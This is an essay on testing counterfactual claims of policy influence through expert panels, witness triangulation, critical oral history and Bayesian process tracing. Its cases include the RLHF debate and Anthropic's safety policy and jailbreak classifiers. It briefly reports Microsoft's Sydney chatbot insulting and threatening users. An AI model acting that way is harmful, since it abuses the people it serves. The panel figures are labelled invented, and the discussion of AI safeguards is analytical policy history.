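The correction works only if the same rule holds with and without the law, and after a decision it probably doesn't. Insiders already know what happened with the law, so only their answer about what would have happened without it is likely to be biased. Bernheim and colleagues warn that their method can't remove a one-sided bias. They recommend questioning people who resemble the decision-makers instead of the decision-makers themselves, and advise against using the method where each case concerns a different individual.

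The method can also fail when the new case lies outside past experience. When the researchers used only sales at the low price, one version of the method predicted a fall of 14.7 points at the high price, about twice the actual fall. A rule based on years when regulation always seemed close might fail just as badly for a company that expects no regulation.

### A panel of four

Suppose a developer published its first framework in November 2025, with risk levels that block a release. Four people estimate what would have happened by the end of 2026 if the legislature had rejected SB 53. The possible outcomes are "same" (a framework with the same limits by the end of 2025), "changed" (a later or weaker one) and "none" (no framework). They also answer 25 test questions about the company's past decisions. All the figures are invented.

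| Respondent | First estimate: same / changed / none | After discussion | Brier score on test questions | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | 80 / 15 / 5 | 60 / 35 / 5 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Company lawyer | 40 / 40 / 20 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Product manager | 70 / 20 / 10 | 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.19 | 20% |
| Former policy employee | 10 / 45 / 45 | 20 / 55 / 25 | 0.19 | 20% |
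| Equal-weight average | 50 / 30 / 20 | 40 / 45 / 15 | | |

During the discussion, the lawyer mentions that the August draft contained no limits on release, so the head of safety and the product manager lower their estimates for "same." The product manager then says that a large customer had asked for a framework in writing, which makes the former employee less confident that there would have been none.

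Each person's weight is proportional to how far their Brier score falls below 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent. This calculation does not use Cooke's formula, which is designed for quantities. The lawyer's margin is 0.15 out of a total of 0.30, so the lawyer's weight is 0.5. The weighted chance of "same" is 0.1 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 20, or 35 percent, compared with 40 percent under equal weights. Discussion changed the average by twice as much as the weighting did.

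The weights are also sensitive to a few outcomes. If two events that the lawyer rated 90 percent likely had not happened, the lawyer's Brier score would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.16, and the lawyer's weight would have fallen from 50 to 36 percent. The panel's estimate for "same" would have risen only from 35 to 36 percent. With four people, the interviewer can reasonably use equal weights and report the weighted result as a check.

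If the respondents agree, the interviewer should also publish their individual estimates for "same," which range from 20 to 60 percent. The next step is to look for the August draft, because two people lowered their estimates based on the lawyer's memory of it. If the draft did contain limits on release, the panel should estimate again.

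## Comparing witnesses whose interests conflict

On the invented panel, the head of safety and the product manager changed their estimates after the lawyer described the August draft. If a reporter phoned all three a week later, each might say that the draft contained no limits on release. Two of them would be repeating the lawyer, including any mistake the lawyer made, so the reporter would have only one independent source.

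In research, triangulation means checking a claim against sources whose likely errors differ. Witnesses from opposing sides are useful for this, but only under certain conditions.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between two witnesses supports a claim if they would probably have disagreed had it been false. Suppose a company's policy manager and a campaigner who spent a year criticizing it both say that the company wrote its safety framework because of a bill. If the manager remembers the planning meeting and the campaigner remembers a worried call from the company's lobbyist, they would have to make separate mistakes for both to be wrong. If both are repeating a newspaper article, a single mistake by the reporter could make both wrong.

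An interviewer can check whether witnesses are relying on a common source by asking "How do you know?" after each important claim, and by asking whom they have discussed the decision with. Shared mistakes also point to a common source. Two people with their own memories of a board meeting may each get the date wrong, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong date. Scholars of medieval manuscripts use shared errors in the same way to work out which scribe copied from which.

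The witnesses also need different reasons to be wrong, which political opponents don't always have. A minister who relied on voluntary promises and an executive who opposes regulation may disagree about almost everything else, but both look better if the company "would have done it anyway," so their agreement on that point is weak evidence.

Even real adversaries share some errors. By the time of the interviews, the campaigner and the manager both know that the framework appeared, so hindsight can make it seem inevitable to both. An email written before the decision is a better check on that error than a third witness.

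### The EAR instrument

In 1999 Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren published a procedure for measuring political influence that builds in a comparison between witnesses. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes its three parts, whose initials give the EAR instrument its name:

1. Ego-perception is the group's own view of what it influenced.
2. Alter-perception is the view of other key players, such as the officials it lobbied.
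3. The researcher's analysis traces the decision step by step, to see whether the evidence supports what the others said.

The procedure works best on a specific claim, such as "we got this clause added in the second week", because a delegate might remember the change and the researcher can look for the draft. A claim like "we shaped the treaty" is too vague for anyone to confirm.

Arts studied environmental groups in international negotiations, where such claims are common. *The political influence of global NGO's* (Arts, 1998) covers the conventions on climate change and biodiversity. Arts and Mack (2003) then examined the Biosafety Protocol, an agreement under the biodiversity convention on trade in living genetically modified organisms. They concluded that environmental groups affected the final text.

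The groups' influence on the Biosafety Protocol is hard to establish because they had powerful allies. Many developing countries also wanted strict rules, while a group of grain-exporting countries, including the United States and Canada, resisted them. If a campaigner asked for a strict clause and got it, dozens of governments might have insisted on that clause anyway.

It matters which delegates the researcher asks. A delegate from a government friendly to the campaigners may credit them out of loyalty, or play down their role to keep the credit for the government. One from an exporting country may exaggerate their role to blame the clause on activists. If the two delegates independently describe the same moment, such as a minister dropping an objection after protests at home, the claim that the campaigners made a difference becomes much more believable. The researcher can then check whether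 the country's instructions to its delegates changed that week.

The researcher also has to avoid treating a group's effort as proof of its influence. Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain that studies of environmental groups have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. A group that never met with officials may still have had influence, since officials may have softened a proposal in advance to avoid a fight. Dür suggests that the European Commission does this with farm lobbies.

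Arts and Verschuren's three sources can also contradict one another, and Dür leaves open what a researcher should do then. A sensible first step is to check whether the witnesses are answering the same question. In one case Dür describes, an oil companies' association helped defeat a proposed European fund to compensate victims of oil spills. The study's author still judged the association not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that an association that gets what it wanted should count as highly influential. Neither disputes what happened to the fund, so more interviews wouldn't settle the argument. An interviewer can avoid this kind of disagreement by asking what the association changed instead of how influential it was.

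### Reputation, success and influence

Researchers who don't trace each decision often use surveys to measure a group's reputation for influence. Surveys are simple and can pick up influence through any channel, including private meetings and public campaigns, but they record what people believe about influence. In European trade policy, Dür reports, campaign groups complain that they have little influence and business has a lot, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse. Surveying only one side would therefore give a clear answer, but the opposite of the one the other side would give.

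Asking neutral experts may not help. Dür warns that they may generalize from a few famous cases, repeat conventional wisdom such as "big companies are powerful," or recite published studies. If three experts agree with a study, they may only be repeating it, in which case their agreement adds no new evidence.

Checking outcomes can show that a reputation is mistaken. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of more than 1,000 companies, associations and other groups on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, though it could protect its interests when few groups opposed it or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

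Getting the preferred outcome still isn't the same as causing it, and even success depends on the comparison. Suppose 0 means no rules for AI developers and 100 means the strictest rules anyone proposes. A company wants 20, campaigners want 90, and the final law is at 50. The company is 30 points from its goal and the campaigners are 40 from theirs, so the company seems to have done better. The result changes once the researcher considers what would have applied without the law:

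| Situation without the law | Change for the company | Change for the campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no rules (10) | From 10 points away to 30: worse off by 20 | From 80 points away to 40: better off by 40 |
| A stricter law (80) | From 60 points away to 30: better off by 30 | From 10 points away to 40: worse off by 30 |

Political scientists use the term reversion point for the policy that applies if a proposal fails. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point. A company's lobbyist and a campaigner may both claim victory over the same law because they imagine different alternatives to it. An interviewer should ask each what they expected to happen if the law failed.

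A measure of closeness can also miss the influence of a country or group with an extreme position. Verschuren and Arts compared pairs of countries in the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention and scored which one's preferences were closer to the result. The United States was scored as having substantially less influence than the European Union and Japan, even though the treaty contained no binding limits on emissions largely because the United States opposed them. Dür suggests that the scoring was at fault because it ignored how far each country had moved the outcome.

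Advisers are similarly prone to crediting their advice for decisions that politicians had already made. Christensen (2022) describes the view that politicians often use experts as cover for such decisions. A scientist who recommends a safeguard and then sees the government request it may sincerely believe that the advice worked, but the official who asked for the advice may know that the minister had already decided to request it.

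Dür thinks that tracing decisions tends to underestimate influence, because some steps leave no evidence, and that comparing outcomes with preferences tends to overestimate it. Using both methods may therefore correct some of the error, but it takes more time for each case, which leaves fewer cases to generalize from.

### Critical oral history

Another approach is to bring former adversaries together. James Blight and Janet Lang developed critical oral history in the 1980s to study the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Former officials from the opposing governments meet with scholars, and everyone has declassified documents from the time. If an official's memory conflicts with a memo, a scholar can bring it up in front of the official's former opponents.

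At a 1989 conference in Moscow, participants discussed how the Cuban missile crisis had ended. The public story was that President Kennedy had stood firm and promised only not to invade Cuba. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador, said that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had also agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Ted Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, then admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary described this as part of the deal. Sorensen had cut the passage while editing the diary for publication.

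Dobrynin and Sorensen's agreement was strong evidence of the trade. Dobrynin had negotiated with Robert Kennedy in person, while Sorensen had read Kennedy's own notes, so neither had learned the story from the other. Their interests also differed, because the trade made the Soviet retreat look less one-sided but damaged the account of American firmness that Sorensen had helped to publish.

Soviet participants also corrected American beliefs about the forces in Cuba. During the crisis, US intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were over 40,000. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov revealed that the troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. An American attack could have started a nuclear war even if it had destroyed every long-range missile.

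Gribkov added that the Soviet commander in Cuba had been free to use these weapons without asking Moscow. Mark Kramer, a Cold War scholar who had earlier criticized the conferences for relying on Soviet testimony that nobody could check in the archives, disputed this. Later documents showed that Moscow had drafted an order giving the commander this authority but hadn't signed it, and that during the crisis it told him not to use the weapons without approval. Gribkov had correctly reported a fact that Americans hadn't known, but his account of the order, which mattered just as much, was wrong, or at least misleading.

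**The conferences were less successful with "what if" questions.** In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, said there had been a secret plan from the last weekend of the crisis. If the Soviets had refused the private offer, the head of the United Nations could have publicly proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Kennedy could have accepted. If the plan existed, it is good evidence that Kennedy might have compromised further instead of attacking. But the story depends on Rusk's memory 25 years later, and some historians doubt it. Even if Rusk was right, Kennedy hadn't yet decided to use the plan.

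In 1997 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, met former North Vietnamese officials in Hanoi to ask whether the two governments had missed chances to avoid or end the war. They discussed an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965. American officials had assumed that Hanoi timed the attack to coincide with a visit to South Vietnam by McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and responded by bombing the North. A Vietnamese general said the local commander had acted independently and hadn't known about the visit.

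If the general was right, the Americans misread the attack, but they might have bombed even if they had read it correctly. Bundy had compared incidents like Pleiku to streetcars, meaning that another would soon come along. The bombing may not have depended on any one incident. If so, correcting the account of Pleiku can't show what the Americans would have done if there had been no such incidents.

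The Vietnamese participants also rejected the idea that both sides had missed opportunities, and placed most of the blame on Washington. Critics objected that McNamara, in searching for misunderstandings, played down a real conflict over who should govern Vietnam. The scholars had far less documentary evidence from Hanoi than from Washington, so they could challenge the Americans more effectively than they could challenge their Vietnamese hosts.

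Blight, Lang and their colleagues took a more disciplined approach at a 2005 conference on whether Kennedy, had he lived, would have sent American combat troops to Vietnam as President Johnson did. They asked participants to study how Kennedy had responded when advisers urged him to use force. He had refused to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1961, for example, but had also raised the number of military advisers there from under 1,000 to about 16,000. Blight and Lang concluded that he would probably have withdrawn. Other participants read the same documents and disagreed.

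A similar conference on an AI safeguard could bring together company staff, officials and campaigners, with drafts and emails to consult. The interviewer should question each of them alone first, because their accounts will no longer be independent after two days together. The conference would be most useful for correcting dates and misunderstandings about what each side intended. Confidentiality agreements and lawsuits would probably prevent it for several years.

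### The 2023 argument about RLHF

People in AI have already argued in public about whether companies would have adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without the work of safety researchers. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a step toward making AI do what people want. It then became part of ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF made that race possible, the researchers helped speed up the technology they worried about, unless companies would have adopted RLHF anyway.

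Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021 and led the language-model team for part of that time. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended the work. The main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared.

Christiano and Habryka both had something at stake. Christiano had spent years on the research and would be less to blame if others were about to do it anyway. Habryka had no such work to defend, but he had been warning for about two years that RLHF would help companies sell AI, and ChatGPT seemed to confirm his warning. Yet both worried about dangerous AI, so their dispute doesn't fit the usual pattern of a company against its critics.

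Christiano argued that RLHF would certainly have come sooner or later, and that its adoption became more overdetermined as it grew more useful to companies. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that training the model to imitate well-written conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, and that no lab focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF program except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

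Their main claims need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that could check it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Fact | OpenAI's records of how it trained each model |
| No other capability-focused lab had its own RLHF program | Fact | Papers and staff from other labs |
| RLHF researchers had earlier said their work might not happen otherwise | Fact | Old comments and emails |
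| ChatGPT would have done about as well with imitation alone | Counterfactual judgment | Tests of similar models trained both ways, as a partial check |
| OpenAI would have adopted RLHF without the safety researchers' early work | Counterfactual judgment | Product teams' plans from before they knew it worked |

Some of the facts can be settled. Habryka put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years. The longer gap supports Habryka's argument that companies had been slow to adopt RLHF. The claim about other labs needs more qualification. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT appeared. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Sparrow therefore shows that DeepMind was interested in RLHF, but not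 that it would have been interested without OpenAI.

OpenAI had also released two similar models, and comparing them comes close to testing the counterfactual. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano considered the second model a modest improvement. Other commenters noted that the models might differ in other ways, and that people use the term RLHF both narrowly and broadly. Because both models were trained using human ratings, the comparison can't show what OpenAI would have built if nobody had collected ratings.

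In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took it as an example of a chatbot made without RLHF, and therefore as evidence that RLHF had made ChatGPT fit to sell. The argument relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Someone else replied that Microsoft could have done much better without RLHF by using better data, and Habryka offered to bet on the point.

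John Schulman was probably the closest witness to OpenAI's own decision, since Christiano thought Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Christiano and Habryka both predicted how Schulman would have responded to a conversation that never took place. Christiano was sure that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and would have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

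**Habryka and Christiano narrowed one disagreement by clarifying what Habryka was counting.** Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had effectively added $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. It turned out that Habryka meant all AI investment worldwide, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Ten billion is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept it. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. They still disagreed, but much less than it had seemed. These estimates are for ChatGPT, and the two men never agreed on how much of its effect to credit to RLHF.

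Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work either made no difference, because RLHF would have happened anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a better form, matters even if someone would eventually have done it. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. He also guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and said the best argument against the work's value was that much of the follow-up research could have waited for larger models. These concessions weakened his own case, which is a reason to think he was sincere, but not that his estimates were right.

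A document from before the dispute supports part of each side's case. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI published an earlier RLHF model, argued that even "purely capabilities focused folks" should be interested. The new method had let a model with 1.3 billion parameters perform as well as one with 175 billion. This fits both Christiano's view that companies would have found RLHF themselves and Habryka's view that it was commercially valuable. But the writer was reacting to OpenAI's results, so the post can't show what companies would have done without those results.

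Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has since said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. When a colleague added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends, Amodei agreed. Amodei has an interest in presenting the scaling of AI as safety work. If his account is accurate, though, OpenAI might have had less reason to build GPT-3 without RLHF, in which case RLHF's effect was much larger than a comparison of two finished models suggests.

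The exchange therefore did not settle how well ChatGPT would have sold without RLHF, or when a lab with no connection to the OpenAI researchers would have adopted it. Labs' later use of RLHF can't settle the second question, because by then they had all seen ChatGPT succeed. Product plans dated 2021 or early 2022 would be better evidence. Several commenters offered the same explanations as Christiano or Habryka, but they were reading the same thread, so counting them wouldn't help settle either question.

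### Reading the pattern of answers

When witnesses with opposing interests agree on a fact, an interviewer can usually rely on it after checking that they learned it separately. Agreement on a counterfactual judgment deserves more caution. If a campaigner and an executive both say that a company would have published its framework anyway, the interviewer should ask each of them why. They may both be relying on the same draft, in which case their agreement is only as reliable as that draft.

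An interviewer should expect witnesses to split along their interests whether or not the company would have acted anyway, so the split is little evidence either way. Interviewing more witnesses from either side or averaging their answers won't help much. It is more useful to list the facts that both sides accept and look for witnesses who depart from their own side's account. The interviewer can also ask each side which document would change its mind.

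If two people on the same side disagree, their shared interest can't explain the difference. Two executives may have been at different meetings or be thinking of different versions of the policy. One may have a private motive, such as a rivalry or a plan to leave. Suppose the chief executive says the company needed no law, and its lawyer says the board approved the budget only after the bill passed its first committee. The lawyer's account deserves particular attention because it is specific and goes against the company's public position. The interviewer should check when the board approved the budget, and ask the chief executive about it without mentioning what the lawyer said.

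## How much weight to give the testimony, calculated on one case

An interviewer who trusts the lawyer's account more than the chief executive's can quantify the difference with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), political scientist Tasha Fairfield, who studied Chile's 2005 tax reform, and physicist Andrew Charman explain how to apply the rule to interviews and documents about a single decision.

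The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the interviewer starts with even odds on whether the company needed the law, and the chief executive says it didn't. Chief executives tend to say this, so suppose the chance of hearing it is 90 percent when it is true and 80 percent when it is false. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the chance that the company didn't need the law rises from 50 to 53 percent. The lawyer says the board approved the budget only after the bill passed its first committee. If a company lawyer has a 30 percent chance of saying so when the company needed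 the law and a 3 percent chance when it didn't, the ratio is 10. That statement alone would raise the chance that the company needed the law from 50 to 91 percent.

The lawyer was unlikely to speak up in either case, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A statement that the speaker would make either way has a ratio near 1, so it leaves the odds almost unchanged. This can be true even when the speaker is honest. A chief executive who sincerely credits the company's values for every good decision will also credit them for good decisions that had other causes.

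### The evidence is that someone said it

Fairfield and Charman advise treating an interview as evidence that a particular person made a statement, not as evidence of what the person stated. In their example, a developing country passes a pension reform. A close adviser to the president says Congress agreed to negotiate after the president warned the public that the pension money would run out. The adviser has little reason to hide this if the warning did win the vote, but also has a good reason to say it if the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. The researcher has to estimate how likely the adviser is to tell this story in each case.

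Some methodologists prefer to rate a source's accuracy in a separate first step. Fairfield and Charman reject this because the adviser's accuracy depends on the very thing the researcher is trying to find out, and someone who is truthful about nearly everything may still lie about bribes.

The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. Members of Chile's governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered ending a tax break for the rich several times before 2005, but had dropped the idea each time because the right-wing opposition resisted. Fairfield thought the opposition finally gave in because the president had tied the tax break to inequality during an election campaign. One rival explanation was Chile's tradition of cooperation between parties. That tradition had existed all along, so the earlier failures counted heavily against this explanation, and Fairfield and Charman set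 the ratio at 1,000. The same interviews had a ratio of only about 2 against another rival explanation, that wealthy Chileans no longer had much money in the tax break.

They prefer to express these ratios in decibels, the scale used for loudness. Every 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten, so a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, which is roughly where they would call evidence decisive.

### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy

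In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), wrote that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks as they had "in the absence of something very much like the RSP." Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He was referring to a few dangerous uses, chiefly helping novices to make chemical or biological weapons.

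Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and was the first company to publish such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. An escape clause let it relax its protections if a rival was pressing ahead without equivalent ones. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency," but Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

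Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because, by Karnofsky's account, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. The protections included Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges. Karnofsky wrote that researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

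He put at least as much emphasis on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners who offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Many of the people involved were busy, and they had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they all knew the company's leaders wanted strong defenses, and a Responsible Scaling Officer followed up across departments. Otherwise, Karnofsky thought, only some people would have made jailbreaks a priority, and the defenses would have been weak.

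Anthropic also published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff proposed loosening a protection, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He was still unsure whether the jailbreak defenses had been worth the effort.

He thought the policy had mixed effects on security. He credited it with a concerted effort to protect model weights, including limits on how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems, and he was glad the company had built up its security capacity. But he worried that this focus had drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements. Staff also disagreed about the target. Some thought it included stopping skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met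 even without the new limits on data. The policy clearly changed what the security staff worked on, but we can't tell from his account how much safer it made the company.

### The revision he was defending

Karnofsky gave this account while explaining a revision he had led. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026, without the commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main argument was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Anthropic turned some stronger protections it had once presented as its own commitments, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the protections it already had. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, though it said the goals were not hard commitments.

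Karnofsky added that the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a long pause, so staff had a strong incentive to find that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but changed their minds, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of Karnofsky's readers were therefore already angry, which gave him a reason to show that the policy had achieved something.

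He had other reasons too. In 2023 he worked with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If the policy achieved nothing, much of his recent work achieved little. People also tend to overestimate their share of joint work, even when they have less at stake.

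His readiness to list failures makes him more believable, but by less than it first seems. To defend version 3.0, he had to show that such policies can work, to justify keeping one, and that the old policy had gone wrong, to justify changing it. The successes and failures he describes fit that argument closely. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be what he calls an ambitious but achievable goal, the kind the new roadmap is meant to contain. The failures came from goals that were vague or out of reach. He may well have learned this from experience, as he says, but someone who had settled on the revision first and looked for examples afterward could have written much the same account.

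On the other hand, the claim isn't flattering to his employer. It implies that the company, which presents itself as careful, needed a written policy before it would properly defend its models against people seeking help with weapons.

### Two links

Suppose a funder wants to know whether METR and other outside advocates brought about these jailbreak defenses. The answer depends on two links:

1. Without the outside advocacy, Anthropic would have had neither the policy nor anything much like it.
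2. Without the policy or anything much like it, Anthropic would not have reached this level of resistance to jailbreaks by February 2026.

The phrase "anything much like it" follows Karnofsky's wording and has to appear in both links. If the first link covered only the actual policy, both links could be true and the conclusion still false, because Anthropic might have written a similar policy on its own and built the same defenses to comply with it.

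Karnofsky's testimony bears mainly on the second link. He advised the teams that put the protections in place, and he saw which decisions caused friction. But he joined full-time only four months before Anthropic switched the protections on, so he may have learned from colleagues why the researchers first took up the problem.

He knows less about the first link. He can describe pitching the idea, but he wasn't on Anthropic's staff when it adopted the policy in 2023, and he doesn't claim that Anthropic would have had no such policy without the pitch. He could truthfully say "we pitched it" whether the pitch persuaded Anthropic or Anthropic was already writing its own policy, so that statement has a ratio near 1. There were also other outside pressures. The UK government asked companies for their safety policies the same month Anthropic published this one.

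### The second link in numbers

All the probabilities below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often people in Karnofsky's position make such claims when the claims are false.

The calculation starts with even odds on the second link. It assumes an 80 percent chance that Karnofsky would make his claim if it was true, and a 50 percent chance if it was false. The first figure is below 100 because he might have missed the policy's effect or left it out. The second is high because of his interests, but no higher than 50 because colleagues who knew better could have contradicted him and he was willing to admit that the policy had failed elsewhere. The ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 1. That is a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62 percent.

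A ratio of 1.6 is 2 decibels of evidence. Fairfield and Charman note that people usually can't notice a change in loudness of less than about 3 decibels. By that comparison, on these figures, a long and fairly candid account from a well-placed insider would barely change a reader's estimate. A reader who trusted Karnofsky much more, and set the ratio at 0.9/0.2, would still reach only 82 percent.

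Suppose a second witness, a researcher on the classifier team, says, "Without the policy, we would have worked on something else." The researcher would look better by claiming to have spotted the danger unprompted, so this is a statement against interest, which courts also find easier to believe. If the chance of hearing it is 40 percent when the second link is true and 10 percent when it is false, the ratio is 4, the odds rise to 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 to 1, and the probability is about 86 percent.

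### When the second witness isn't independent

This multiplication is valid only if the 40 and 10 percent already take Karnofsky's statement into account, because two people who tell the same story may have gotten it from the same source.

Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in Chile. A finance ministry official and a former president both told Fairfield that the argument about inequality had forced the opposition to give way. The two had presumably discussed the reform at length and would have shared an analysis of it whichever explanation was right. Fairfield and Charman therefore counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 10. Counting them separately, at 10 each, would have given a ratio of 100.

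If the researcher at Anthropic is only repeating what Karnofsky told the staff, the chance of hearing the statement is 40 percent whether or not it is true, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 62 percent. If there is an even chance that the researcher is repeating him, the chance of hearing the statement when it is false is halfway between 10 and 40 percent, or 25 percent. The table shows the results, and two more for a reader who starts out more doubtful.

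| Assumptions | Starting chance | Karnofsky's ratio | Researcher's ratio | After Karnofsky | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher speaks independently | 50% | 0.8/0.5 | 0.4/0.1 | 62% | 86% |
| Even chance that the researcher is repeating Karnofsky | 50% | 0.8/0.5 | 0.4/0.25 | 62% | 72% |
| Researcher is repeating Karnofsky | 50% | 0.8/0.5 | 0.4/0.4 | 62% | 62% |
| Doubtful reader, same trust in independent witnesses | 25% | 0.8/0.5 | 0.4/0.1 | 35% | 68% |
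| Doubtful reader, less trust in both witnesses | 25% | 0.8/0.7 | 0.4/0.2 | 28% | 43% |

Someone could reasonably start at 25 percent, because Anthropic had reasons to build the defenses without any policy. Many of its staff worry about biological weapons, and governments and large customers might have asked for them. In the last row, the claim remains less likely than not even when two witnesses agree.

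Karnofsky's sentence also gives no date. He might have written the same thing if, without the policy, Anthropic would have reached the same level a year later. Suppose a reader gives equal chances to three possibilities: that without the policy Anthropic would never have reached this level, that it would have done so later, and that it would have done so by February 2026 anyway. If Karnofsky had an 80 percent chance of making the claim in each of the first two cases and a 50 percent chance in the third, the chances become 38, 38 and 24 percent. His testimony is slight evidence against the third possibility but doesn't help distinguish between the first two, so the interviewer would have to ask him about those.

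### Multiplying the two links

The funder needs both links to hold. Karnofsky's account does little to change the probability of the first, so suppose it stays at 50 percent. With the independent researcher, the chance that both hold is 0.5 × 0.86, or 43 percent. With Karnofsky alone, it is 0.5 × 0.62, or 31 percent. A skeptic who gave the first link 30 percent and used the last row of the table would get 0.3 × 0.43, or about 13 percent.

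An advocate who quoted Karnofsky to show that outside advocacy produced Anthropic's jailbreak defenses would therefore be using evidence about one link to support both. Even though the quotation would be accurate and the witness well informed, the conclusion would be more likely false than true on the main figures.

Strictly, the second figure should be the chance that the second link holds in a world without the advocacy, because the funder is asking about that world. Without advocates talking about misuse, Anthropic's researchers might have been less interested in jailbreaks, which would make the second link more likely to hold. Or they might have built defenses in the time they spent on the policy, which would make it less likely. The product also covers only influence that passed through the policy. If METR's staff persuaded a researcher directly, their advocacy could have mattered even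 if the first link is false.

### Which records to look for

The first link is the better one to check first. If records confirmed it, the chance that both links hold would double from 43 to 86 percent. Confirming the second link would raise that chance only to 50 percent.

For the first link, the most useful records would be Anthropic's earliest drafts of the policy and its correspondence with METR. A draft with capability levels and matching protections, dated before anyone outside had suggested them, would count heavily against the advocates. An email from a manager asking why the company should take up METR's proposal at all would count in their favor.

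For the second link, an interviewer could ask for research plans from before September 2023. Suppose the chance of finding a funded plan for strong jailbreak defenses is 5 percent if the policy was necessary and 50 percent if it wasn't. Finding one has a ratio of 0.1 and would lower the 86 percent to 39 percent. Finding none after a thorough search has a ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and would raise it to 92 percent. Finding none would be much weaker evidence if Anthropic searched its own records and nobody could check.

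Records of arguments inside the company would help too. Karnofsky says many teams raised questions about exemptions and changes to the classifiers. Emails showing that product managers asked to weaken a classifier and gave up because of the policy would support his account of how the policy worked, while emails showing that they gave up because a large customer had asked for the protection would support a rival explanation.

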